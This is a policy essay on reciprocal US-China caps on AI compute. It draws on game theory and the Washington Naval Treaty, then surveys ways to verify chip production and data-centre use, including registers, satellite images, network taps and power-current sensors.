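A state has no reason to keep a compute limit once its rival abandons one, and an agreement could rely on this for enforcement. The United States and China would each cap their own compute, and if one exceeded its cap, the other would lift its own. The violator would then face renewed competition, a punishment that does not require control over its chip supply. Keohane argued in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) that states, with no government above them, can cooperate only in ways that fit sovereignty and self-help, and a reciprocal cap fits both.

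Even a self-sufficient state that breaks the caps would lose the other side's restraint, which lowers P, the payoff after the response, in the compliance condition. But this threat deters only a state that expects to do worse in an open race than under the caps, so it would do little to deter a China that thought it would win the race.

### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

The simplest rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which Axelrod (2000) defines as cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's previous move. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, had earlier run two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. Tit-for-tat depends on what he calls the shadow of the future, meaning that players who do not know when the game will end can gain more from continued cooperation than from one successful betrayal.

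Axelrod and Keohane (1985) applied these ideas to world politics in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. They add that how well reciprocity works depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate. China might answer an American violation of the compute limits by withholding rare earths, and Washington might lift its compute cap during a dispute over Taiwan. Each government would then have trouble telling which act the other was punishing.

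Tit-for-tat also works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose American analysts wrongly conclude that China has exceeded its cap, and the United States expands for one period. China copies the expansion in the next period, the United States copies China in the one after, and they keep alternating although neither meant to cheat. A second false alarm would then make both expand at once, and under strict tit-for-tat neither would stop.

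One remedy is to forgive some apparent violations. In the earlier example, the rival gets 3 per period if it complies, 5 if it breaks the limit without a response, and 2 once the other side responds. If the other side forgives a third of violations at random, constant cheating brings an average of 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3, the same as complying. Forgiving more than a third would make cheating better for the rival than complying.

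Another remedy is a graduated response, in which each state adds only a fraction of what the other has just added. If the fraction is half, a false report of 100,000 extra accelerators leads to 50,000 real ones, then 25,000, and so on, for a total of about 100,000. If it is nine tenths, the total is 900,000. The smaller response settles disputes faster, but it lets a real violator keep more of its gain.

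Unlike moves in a game, chips also remain after the dispute ends, so the first steps of a response should be easy to reverse. A state could ask for an explanation, then for an inspection, then switch on accelerators from a declared reserve, and order new ones only if all that failed. It could make the first request through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the summit mainly for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

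### How fast the other state must respond

Suppose the limits allow one state 10 million H100-equivalents and the other 6 million, which gives the second state 37.5% of their combined compute. If the second state covertly adds 1 million a year, its share rises to 39.4% if the response comes after 6 months, and to 42.9% if it comes after 18.

To restore the ratio, the larger state has to add 10/6, or about 1.67, accelerators for each one the violator adds. If the violator keeps building, the time needed is:

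catch-up time = detection lag × rv / (g − rv)

Here r is the ratio of the caps, and v and g are the yearly additions of the violator and the responding state. If g is below 1.67 million, the larger state never catches up.

| Response comes after | Smaller state's share | Catch-up time at 2 million a year | At 3 million a year | At 5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39.4% | 30 months | 7.5 months | 3 months |
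| 18 months | 42.9% | 90 months | 22.5 months | 9 months |

American companies could easily reach 5 million a year now, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. But a cap would shrink that capacity. If 10 million accelerators last five years each, replacing them takes only 2 million a year, and factories built for that demand would put the United States in the slowest column. TSMC could switch some production from phone processors to accelerators, though memory, packaging and electricity might then limit the increase. TSMC also makes most of these chips in Taiwan, where a Chinese blockade could stop the response.

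The larger state could keep spare factories or a reserve of stored accelerators to make its threat credible. Either would also help that state break the limit, so the smaller state would want to monitor them.

The threat has to work in the other direction too. If the larger state secretly added 1 million a year, the smaller one would need to add 600,000 a year to keep the ratio. That is about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so China could barely respond today, though by 2030 it might respond easily. Chip self-sufficiency would free China from the threat of a cutoff, but it would also let China punish an American violation for the first time. That might make it easier for China to trust a mutual limit.

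Retaliation restores the ratio but leaves both states with more compute. If the larger state responds after 18 months and then adds 3 million H100-equivalents a year, the two states' combined compute will have grown from 16 million to 25 million by the time the ratio returns to 5:3. As in Gan's model, a government that feared losing control of AI might not want to carry out a threat to retaliate.

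### Equal caps or a ratio

China would probably find equal caps easier to accept, because the treaty would not formally rank it below its rival. But if both states could own 10 million H100-equivalents, the state with less compute could lawfully add 4 million, as much as it would gain from four years of cheating in the example. If both caps were 6 million, the state with more compute would have to give up 4 million. Setting the caps as a ratio would avoid both problems by preserving the leader's advantage, which the other state may resent.

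An agreement could set some limits equally and others by ratio. Scher and colleagues would apply the same training thresholds to every member, and they acknowledge that this would give up the American lead in AI. Negotiators could combine such thresholds with unequal caps on each country's stock of accelerators. The main naval powers did something similar in 1922, when they set one maximum size for every country's battleships and unequal totals for their fleets.

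### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States was planning a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Japan had begun an expensive building programme. Britain could hardly afford to compete, and American voters did not want to. The United States invited the naval powers to Washington in November 1921, where Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many they already had.

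Five countries signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

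The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total capital ship tonnage of the three largest navies in a ratio of 5:5:3, the same ratio as the hypothetical compute caps. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The three countries had to scrap 70 ships they had built or planned. They had six months to make most of these ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

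Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of American strength, which they considered the minimum for defeating the US fleet. The 60% limit gave Japan 52,500 fewer tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose a building race. He also saw that a treaty would make the American fleet smaller and less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew how far Japan would compromise.

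In return, Japan gained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii or Singapore, and it made Japan the strongest power in its region. A compute agreement might similarly compensate China for a lower cap, for example with an American promise not to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Washington Naval Treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited only the individual ships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies promptly competed to build cruisers of that size. A limit on large AI clusters could likewise lead companies to build many clusters just below the threshold.

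The treaty also did not provide for inspections. Countries mostly respected the limits on capital ships for more than a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide, but they exploited the definitions. Japan built a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, that was too light to count as a carrier under the treaty. Italy understated the weight of its cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed several gaps by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it gave Japan a better ratio in some of these classes.

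Many Japanese officers still regarded the 5:5:3 ratio as an insult, and their influence grew after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In talks in London in October 1934, Japan proposed a common upper limit for the leading navies and drastic cuts in "offensive" ships, according to a press report from that month, *Naval Talks in London*. In November, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an American audience that his government considered any ratio inappropriate and would give notice that it was leaving the treaty, according to another press report, *No Ratios*.

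Japan gave that notice on 29 December 1934. The State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. Two years' notice from one member ended the treaty for all five, so the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Japan had walked out of a further naval conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan, but it had little effect.

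Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought the United States had undermined the naval arrangement by building too little. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he wrote that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build up to treaty strength. He blamed the Depression, the policies of two previous administrations and the apparent strength of American pacifists. A reciprocal compute limit could fail in the same way if one state doubted that the other would rebuild the factories it had closed.

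Grew wrongly guessed that Japan could not afford a race, since the armed forces already took about 47% of its 1935–36 budget, and that it would compromise once America's new ships were ready. Japan began building battleships far above the old limit in 1937, and in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had argued for staying in the treaty because the United States could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three. The threat of renewed competition was real, but it did not persuade the people making Japan's decisions.

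### A ratio fixed while China depends on imports

Japan's industry had not caught up with America's by 1934, so a shift in power explains only part of why the treaty ended. Japanese politics had changed, and the ratio had become a symbol of inferiority. A self-sufficient China could have the same grievance, and its chip factories would make its demand for parity harder to refuse than Japan's.

The starting point would also be more lopsided. Epoch AI's forecasts imply a ratio of about 26:1 between the compute Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026. But on its optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make at least half as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2026. Beijing would have little reason to sign a permanent ratio based on 2026 output when it could expect much better terms four years later.

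Negotiators could instead write the change into the agreement. If the smaller state's cap rose by 500,000 a year, it would reach 10 million after eight years. Cheating by 1 million a year would get it there in four years but risk a response from the other side. A patient government might prefer the slower route. But the American government would have to concede future parity when it signed, and the Senate might never ratify that.

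Withdrawal from a compute agreement would be more dangerous than withdrawal from a naval treaty was, because the departing state would already have its accelerators. A battleship took three years or more to build, so two years' notice gave the other countries time to respond before a new one was at sea.

### Four objections

American critics would object that the United States is ahead and should not give up its lead. A ratio would preserve part of that lead, and the United States would get Chinese restraint in return, much as Japan got American restraint in 1922. The value of this trade depends on how long the lead would last without an agreement. If American companies could stay far ahead for a decade, capping them would give up a large advantage. If China is going to close the gap anyway, the United States would get a better ratio by signing early than by waiting.

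A violator might also gain a decisive advantage before the other side could respond. In the example, 18 months of cheating yields 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed, these chips could reach Scher and colleagues' threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. A change of a few percentage points in the share of compute is therefore a poor measure of what the hidden chips could train. Reciprocal caps are better suited to preventing a slow build-up than a sudden breakout. Preventing a breakout calls for close monitoring of how each side uses the accelerators it already has.

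Chips also differ in quality, so the choice of unit matters. If the caps of 10 million and 6 million counted individual chips, the larger state could fill its quota with Nvidia B300s and have about 38 million H100-equivalents. The smaller state would have about 3 million if it used Huawei's Ascend 950DT, making the ratio of computing power almost 13:1 instead of the intended 5:3.

H100-equivalents reduce that problem, but the conversion depends on which measure of performance negotiators choose. Huawei's planned 960DT does well on memory bandwidth and badly on 4-bit training calculations. The naval powers faced a similar problem and defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. British designers then used that water, which did not count toward standard displacement, as part of a battleship's protection against torpedoes. A compute agreement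 would also need a precise formula, with regular revisions as companies learned to design around it.

Governments would sign the agreement, but private companies own most American accelerators. The 1922 naval treaty covered private shipyards by banning oversized ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any member, even for foreign customers. Members also had to tell each other about warships their shipyards were building for non-members, and could not sell their own warships to foreign navies. Similar wording could cover Nvidia, Alibaba and exports to third countries. It would not settle whose cap should include American chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, so the agreement would have to count chips either by user or by location.

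Private ownership might even make the threat of retaliation more credible, because companies would want to expand as soon as the government lifted the cap. They would also lobby for a low standard of proof that the other side had cheated.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

The most prominent American call for restraint came with conditions that Beijing rejected. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay on 12 September that developers should slow down. He predicted that if researchers did not agree to this, swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

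Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that Amodei's essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. This amounts to a mutual slowdown in which the United States keeps its lead. The plan might appeal to Washington more than equal caps would, but China would have to accept both restraint and supply controls.

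Trump played down government action the next day. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", a view that leaves little reason to hold back a leader. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. These replies criticize the conditions more than the idea of slowing down, but they contain no counter-offer.

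The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if Washington also restricts China's access to compute. Reciprocal caps could be one answer, since both countries would limit themselves. Lee also said that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. A cap enforced through competition would not require either country to accept such a chokepoint.

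The US-China trade truce suggests how the two countries might keep such a bargain. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" instead of all at once, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington turns tougher. The truce has survived this approach so far. Under a compute limit, though, a government that deliberately delayed meeting its commitments could look much like one that was cheating.

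## Counting chips made in the rival's own factories

Neither the United States nor China can enforce a cap on accelerators unless it can count the other's. A chip register would provide the count by listing every accelerator with its type, serial number, owner and location. No such register exists, but chip companies already keep many of the records it would need. For most of the world's accelerators, those companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Once China makes its own chips, the records for those chips will be in Chinese factories, and the United States will see them only if China agrees.

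*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a hardware-based agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding the chips that already exist, and checking what the chips at monitored sites are doing. If tracking works, no new chips can be hidden after the agreement begins, so inspectors need to search for hidden chips only at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking would work today because so few companies make the essential parts.

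### Following a chip from the factory

Tracking an Nvidia accelerator starts at TSMC, which knows how many wafers it has processed for each customer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they have delivered. Once TSMC has joined the processor and memory, the finished accelerator can be entered in the register under its own number. Inspectors then follow shipping records to a data centre and confirm that the accelerator arrived.

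The different records check one another. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 8 million, nobody can have packaged more than 1 million accelerators. Inspectors can also compare what they find with a running total:

expected stock = starting inventory + chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed under supervision

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters and require an update at least every 90 days. States would announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a similar system that would also list chipmaking machines.

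Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on a register. If 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, so the method also depends on an accurate count at the factory. Even a friendly factory can count correctly without knowing who will use the chips, as TSMC could have done with the wafers that Huawei got through another company.

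### Records inside China

| What inspectors need to know | Who knows it for an Nvidia chip | Who would know it for a Huawei chip |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed and working processors | TSMC | SMIC |
| Memory stacks delivered | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, or whoever makes Huawei's own memory |
| Finished accelerators | TSMC | Chinese packaging companies |
| Buyers and destinations | Nvidia and server makers | Huawei and its customers |
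| Chipmaking machines in use | ASML and other toolmakers | The same toolmakers, and increasingly Chinese ones |

Toolmakers would be Washington's only remaining outside source of information on how many chips Huawei gets from SMIC. ASML's sales records can be used to estimate the most chips SMIC could make, but not how many are for AI, because SMIC uses the same machines to make phone chips. ASML's service engineers may learn more, though China could forbid them to share it. If the countries that supply the tools responded to a violation by withdrawing those engineers, they would lose this source when they most needed to know what the factories were doing.

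Koopmanschap and Barten write that the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". That may well be right, since McGuire (2025) told Congress that China lagged behind the leaders in making both advanced chips and the equipment for them. But CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that export controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. A compute limit that has to last for decades cannot rely on a forecast for the next few years.

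Chipmaking is concentrated, so inspectors have few factories to watch, and those factories are in places where Washington has influence. A self-sufficient China would remove only the second advantage, because its chip industry is concentrated too. Inspectors could cover SMIC and CXMT about as easily as TSMC if Beijing let them in.

The paper's last resort also fails without Beijing's consent. If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production there, which they consider feasible because there are so few factories, packaging plants and memory makers. The United States might be able to make TSMC stop, but only Beijing could order SMIC to, and cutting off foreign servicing might take more than a year to have much effect.

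Inspectors would also have to keep searching for hidden chips indefinitely, because China could divert some of each year's production. Checking what declared chips are doing would not get harder, but inspectors would learn less from it about China's total compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, or the legal and commercial objections to inspection. By their count, seven of the eight proposals they compare include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

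### Counting at a Chinese factory

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting chip factories to find out how many chips they make and what kind, and says continuous monitoring is also possible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would combine inspectors with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They rate this as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. All the ratings also assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, so they describe technical difficulty rather than the chance that Beijing would agree.

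The number of wafers a factory processes is a poor guide to the number of working chips it makes. Suppose a factory processes 56,000 wafers a year, each with 60 processors, and declares that 30% of the processors work, or about 1 million. If the true yield is 31.5%, it has about 50,000 more than it declares. Understating the yield by just 0.3 percentage points would leave about 10,000 undeclared. Yields can also change quickly, as SMIC's reportedly have, so inspectors couldn't use last year's figure to check this year's. They would have to watch the testing, count the failures and see them destroyed.

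Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory is another way to estimate how many accelerators China has made. To hide 10,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, China would also have to hide 80,000 stacks and the packaging work that joined them to the processors. This check is strongest while Chinese high-bandwidth memory is scarce. It would miss accelerators without that memory, such as Huawei's 950PR.

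*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes using several complete sets of checks, so that if one fails, the others still work. If three independent checks each had a 20% chance of missing a diversion, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But Beijing could tell SMIC, CXMT and the packagers to falsify their records in the same way. Those records would then amount to a single check, so inspectors would need to make their own counts at each stage.

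Making chip counts more reliable can mean revealing secrets. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each step that makes verification more certain may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves some doubt. Washington could use SMIC's yields to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. China would presumably demand the same access to TSMC, where its inspectors could learn about better processes than SMIC's. Most TSMC factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party to the deal, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

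Inspectors could stay outside the factory to protect such secrets. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are much easier to carry out. Factories usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so in the example above about 22 boxes would hold 10,000 working processors. Inspectors at a gate would have to open every box, and they would still need the test results to know how many processors worked.

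### What a small error adds up to

If China makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year, a 1% error in the count is 10,000 chips a year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites might start to miss data centres smaller than about that size. A 5% error over three years is 150,000 chips, which the owner could divide among thirty sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could train one model across many such sites and would tolerate a cost increase of, say, 30% to avoid detection.

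How much these errors matter depends on the compute limit. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. The table assumes that the hidden chips run at 40% of peak speed and lose no performance from being in separate places.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
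|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1% error for one year) | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 150,000 (5% error for three years) | 4.6 hours | 6.3 months |

No plausible factory count could protect the lower limit. For the higher limit, a 1% error in a single year would do little harm, but a 5% error that went unnoticed for three years could be enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a prohibited training run take at least 100 times as long. Training on a hidden 1% of a state's chips just meets that standard, since it takes 100 times as long as training on all of them. Training on a hidden 5% takes only 20 times as long.

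Honest mistakes would partly cancel out. If the count were as likely to be 50,000 chips too high as 50,000 too low each year, the typical error after three years would be about 87,000, or 50,000 × √3. A rival that cheats would skew the count in the same direction every year, so the right figure to plan for is the full three-year total of 150,000.

Inspectors also have to count more accurately as output grows. If China made 12 million H100-equivalents a year, as it might by 2030, inspectors would have to count to within 0.08% to keep the yearly error below 10,000.

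### Chips that already exist

An error in the starting inventory does not grow, but later factory counts will not correct it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.12 million had Chinese owners and 3.36 million had smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

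If China left a tenth of those 1.12 million chips out of its first declaration, it would start with 112,000 hidden chips. Undercounting production by 5%, at 1 million chips a year, would take more than two years to add that many. The hidden chips would eventually wear out, but better algorithms would make them more useful in the meantime.

Sales records from Nvidia and its distributors could help inspectors check how many chips China had imported, except for smuggled ones. For Ascend chips made before the agreement, inspectors would have to rely on records from Huawei and SMIC. Old production records helped inspectors in South Africa, but the government there wanted them to succeed. China would be keeping its chips and might prefer that Washington not know how many it had.

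Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They therefore reject the idea that the world could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. Their argument applies equally to counting errors at the factory.

### Limits on production

Scher and colleagues' draft would let its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips are produced each year. The limit would allow for replacements and modest growth but prevent a state from stockpiling chips for a breakout. If a state may own 6 million H100-equivalents and each lasts five years, it needs 1.2 million replacements a year. Lower output also means that the same percentage error in the count represents fewer chips.

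A limit on output does not reduce the factories' capacity. If the factories could make 3 million chips a year, a state that abandoned the agreement could more than double its production without adding any capacity. Inspectors could detect idle capacity more easily than a few thousand missing chips, but it would let the state break out faster. A stricter agreement would also limit the number of chipmaking machines.

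Under the draft agreement, member states could normally trade finished AI chips with each other, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within a country, would need the Executive Council's consensus. The United States could therefore stop SMIC from buying a lithography machine made in Shanghai, and China could block ASML's deliveries to factories in Arizona. The draft also restricts research on better ways to make AI chips. If such research stopped everywhere, Chinese chipmakers would remain behind TSMC and dependent on some foreign equipment for longer. That would preserve part of the supplier states' leverage, which gives China a strong reason to refuse.

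### Members that later leave

States in an agreement could also adopt the same export controls, with an international authority issuing the licences. Scher and Thiergart see this as a way to keep chips from spreading, but write that it is hard to design controls that still work if a country later decides to break the agreement. A country that left would keep every machine it had bought as a member. If it made its own accelerators, it could also sell them to countries that the other members were trying to stop from getting chips.

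Scher and colleagues are especially worried that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry under it and then withdraw. They therefore treat equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing for many. The veto they propose would come too late for the machines China already has, and it would bind China's own toolmakers only while China stayed in the agreement.

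Scher and Thiergart want governments to start concentrating chips and the supply chain well before any agreement. For example, they mention extending American export controls to every country that is not a close ally. They acknowledge that this might speed up China's own chip production, which would weaken the concentration that makes tracking possible.

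## Observing data centres directly

A factory count shows how many accelerators a state has made. The state can use those accelerators to comply with a training limit or to break it, so the other side also has to find the data centres and learn what runs in them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by the access they need. Some work from outside the country, some need its permission, and some need special hardware. Methods that need more cooperation tend to give better evidence but also expose more of the inspected state's secrets.

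### Satellite images and power records

A satellite image shows a site's buildings, electrical equipment and cooling systems. Taking one doesn't require any state's agreement, and the image reveals little beyond the site's position and size. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, which leaves the site as heat. A facility with that many would fit in about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings of that size have. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

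Their detection threshold is based on a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not how small a site a thorough search could find. Intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide its data centres, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. A thousand H100s, well below the size that satellites reliably reveal, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Satellite images can therefore help enforce a limit near the frontier, but they do almost nothing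 to enforce one as low as Scher and colleagues propose.

Electricity records show how much power a customer uses and when. Most businesses use less at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same power around the clock. The records could therefore help identify a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above, or show that a supposedly idle one is running. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The records also would not show which data centres run AI, and there are many large ones to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many in China.

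Inspectors would need the electricity companies' cooperation, and state-owned companies run China's grid, so Washington would be relying on records from the government it was checking. Complete records would also expose the activity of many unrelated industries, so Beijing might release only those for large, constant loads. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could defeat power monitoring fairly easily, and they recommend it mainly as a cross-check on images.

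### Whistleblowers and interviews

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a supplement because states could evade them.

Employees can reveal a violation even at a site that no sensor covers. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A whistleblower programme could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors and offer rewards for accurate reports. Inspectors would compare employees' accounts to find inconsistencies.

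Whistleblower reports and staff interviews need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. Their reliability is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American who disclosed a classified project would also risk prison. Both countries would have to change their laws to protect people who report violations. Employees also know about model designs and security, so the agreement would have to limit what inspectors could ask them.

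Interviews could become less useful if AI takes over more of AI development, because there would be fewer people to interview. Intelligence agencies could still collect evidence without the other state's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, though a government may be reluctant to publish evidence that would expose its sources.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the accelerators, record their types and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction, and inspectors could check data centres the same way to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

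Inspectors who visit a data centre can confirm that the declared chips are present, but not what the chips are computing. They also learn about the site's layout, networks and physical security. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, they can have it switched off and check that it stays off, as the draft treaty provides. The check works on any chip and reveals nothing about the software, but the owner loses the use of the chip.

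### Network limits and taps

Inspectors could limit how much data enters and leaves a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could answer users' requests but could not efficiently join other groups to train one large model, because the groups would have to exchange updates constantly.

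Suppose the link out of a group of chips is limited to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at 4 bytes each. Sending one set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take almost six days over that link, and ordinary training needs thousands of such exchanges. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 600 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

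A network tap copies the data passing through a cable so inspectors can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Taps between chips would give the fullest evidence, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that they would require changes to advanced hardware, and that inspectors could not use encrypted data without the key. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

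*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps where a data centre connects to the outside world and recording hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from it or find different data that gives the same code. Inspectors can therefore hold the hashes while the operator keeps the data secret. If inspectors later ask to test part of the data, the operator cannot substitute other data, because its hash would not match the recorded one.

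### Power sensors

Inspectors can also clamp a sensor around an accelerator's power cable and measure the current. Each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters, which draws less power than the calculations before it and causes a recognisable dip in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on a single Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Their program distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of models that were new to it.

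They then tried four ways of disguising training. An improved version of the program caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a disguise that works makes a violation take longer.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current supplied to GPUs during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

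Kimpson used one H200 and a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. At the false alarm rate in that test, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger them at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips, but this approach needs testing on large clusters.

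The method also depends on a trustworthy reference recording. If inspectors leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant false alarms, which at least shows that something is wrong. If training takes place during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need some control over what the chips run during the recording.

Electrical current readings reveal much less than network traffic, but they can still leak sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, so inspectors might be able to use a coarser sensor that leaks less.

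### Checks built into chips

Some accelerators already have relevant security features. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. Confidential Computing lets parties process encrypted data on a chip without showing it to each other. A chip with both could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and inspectors could check the certificate without seeing the model.

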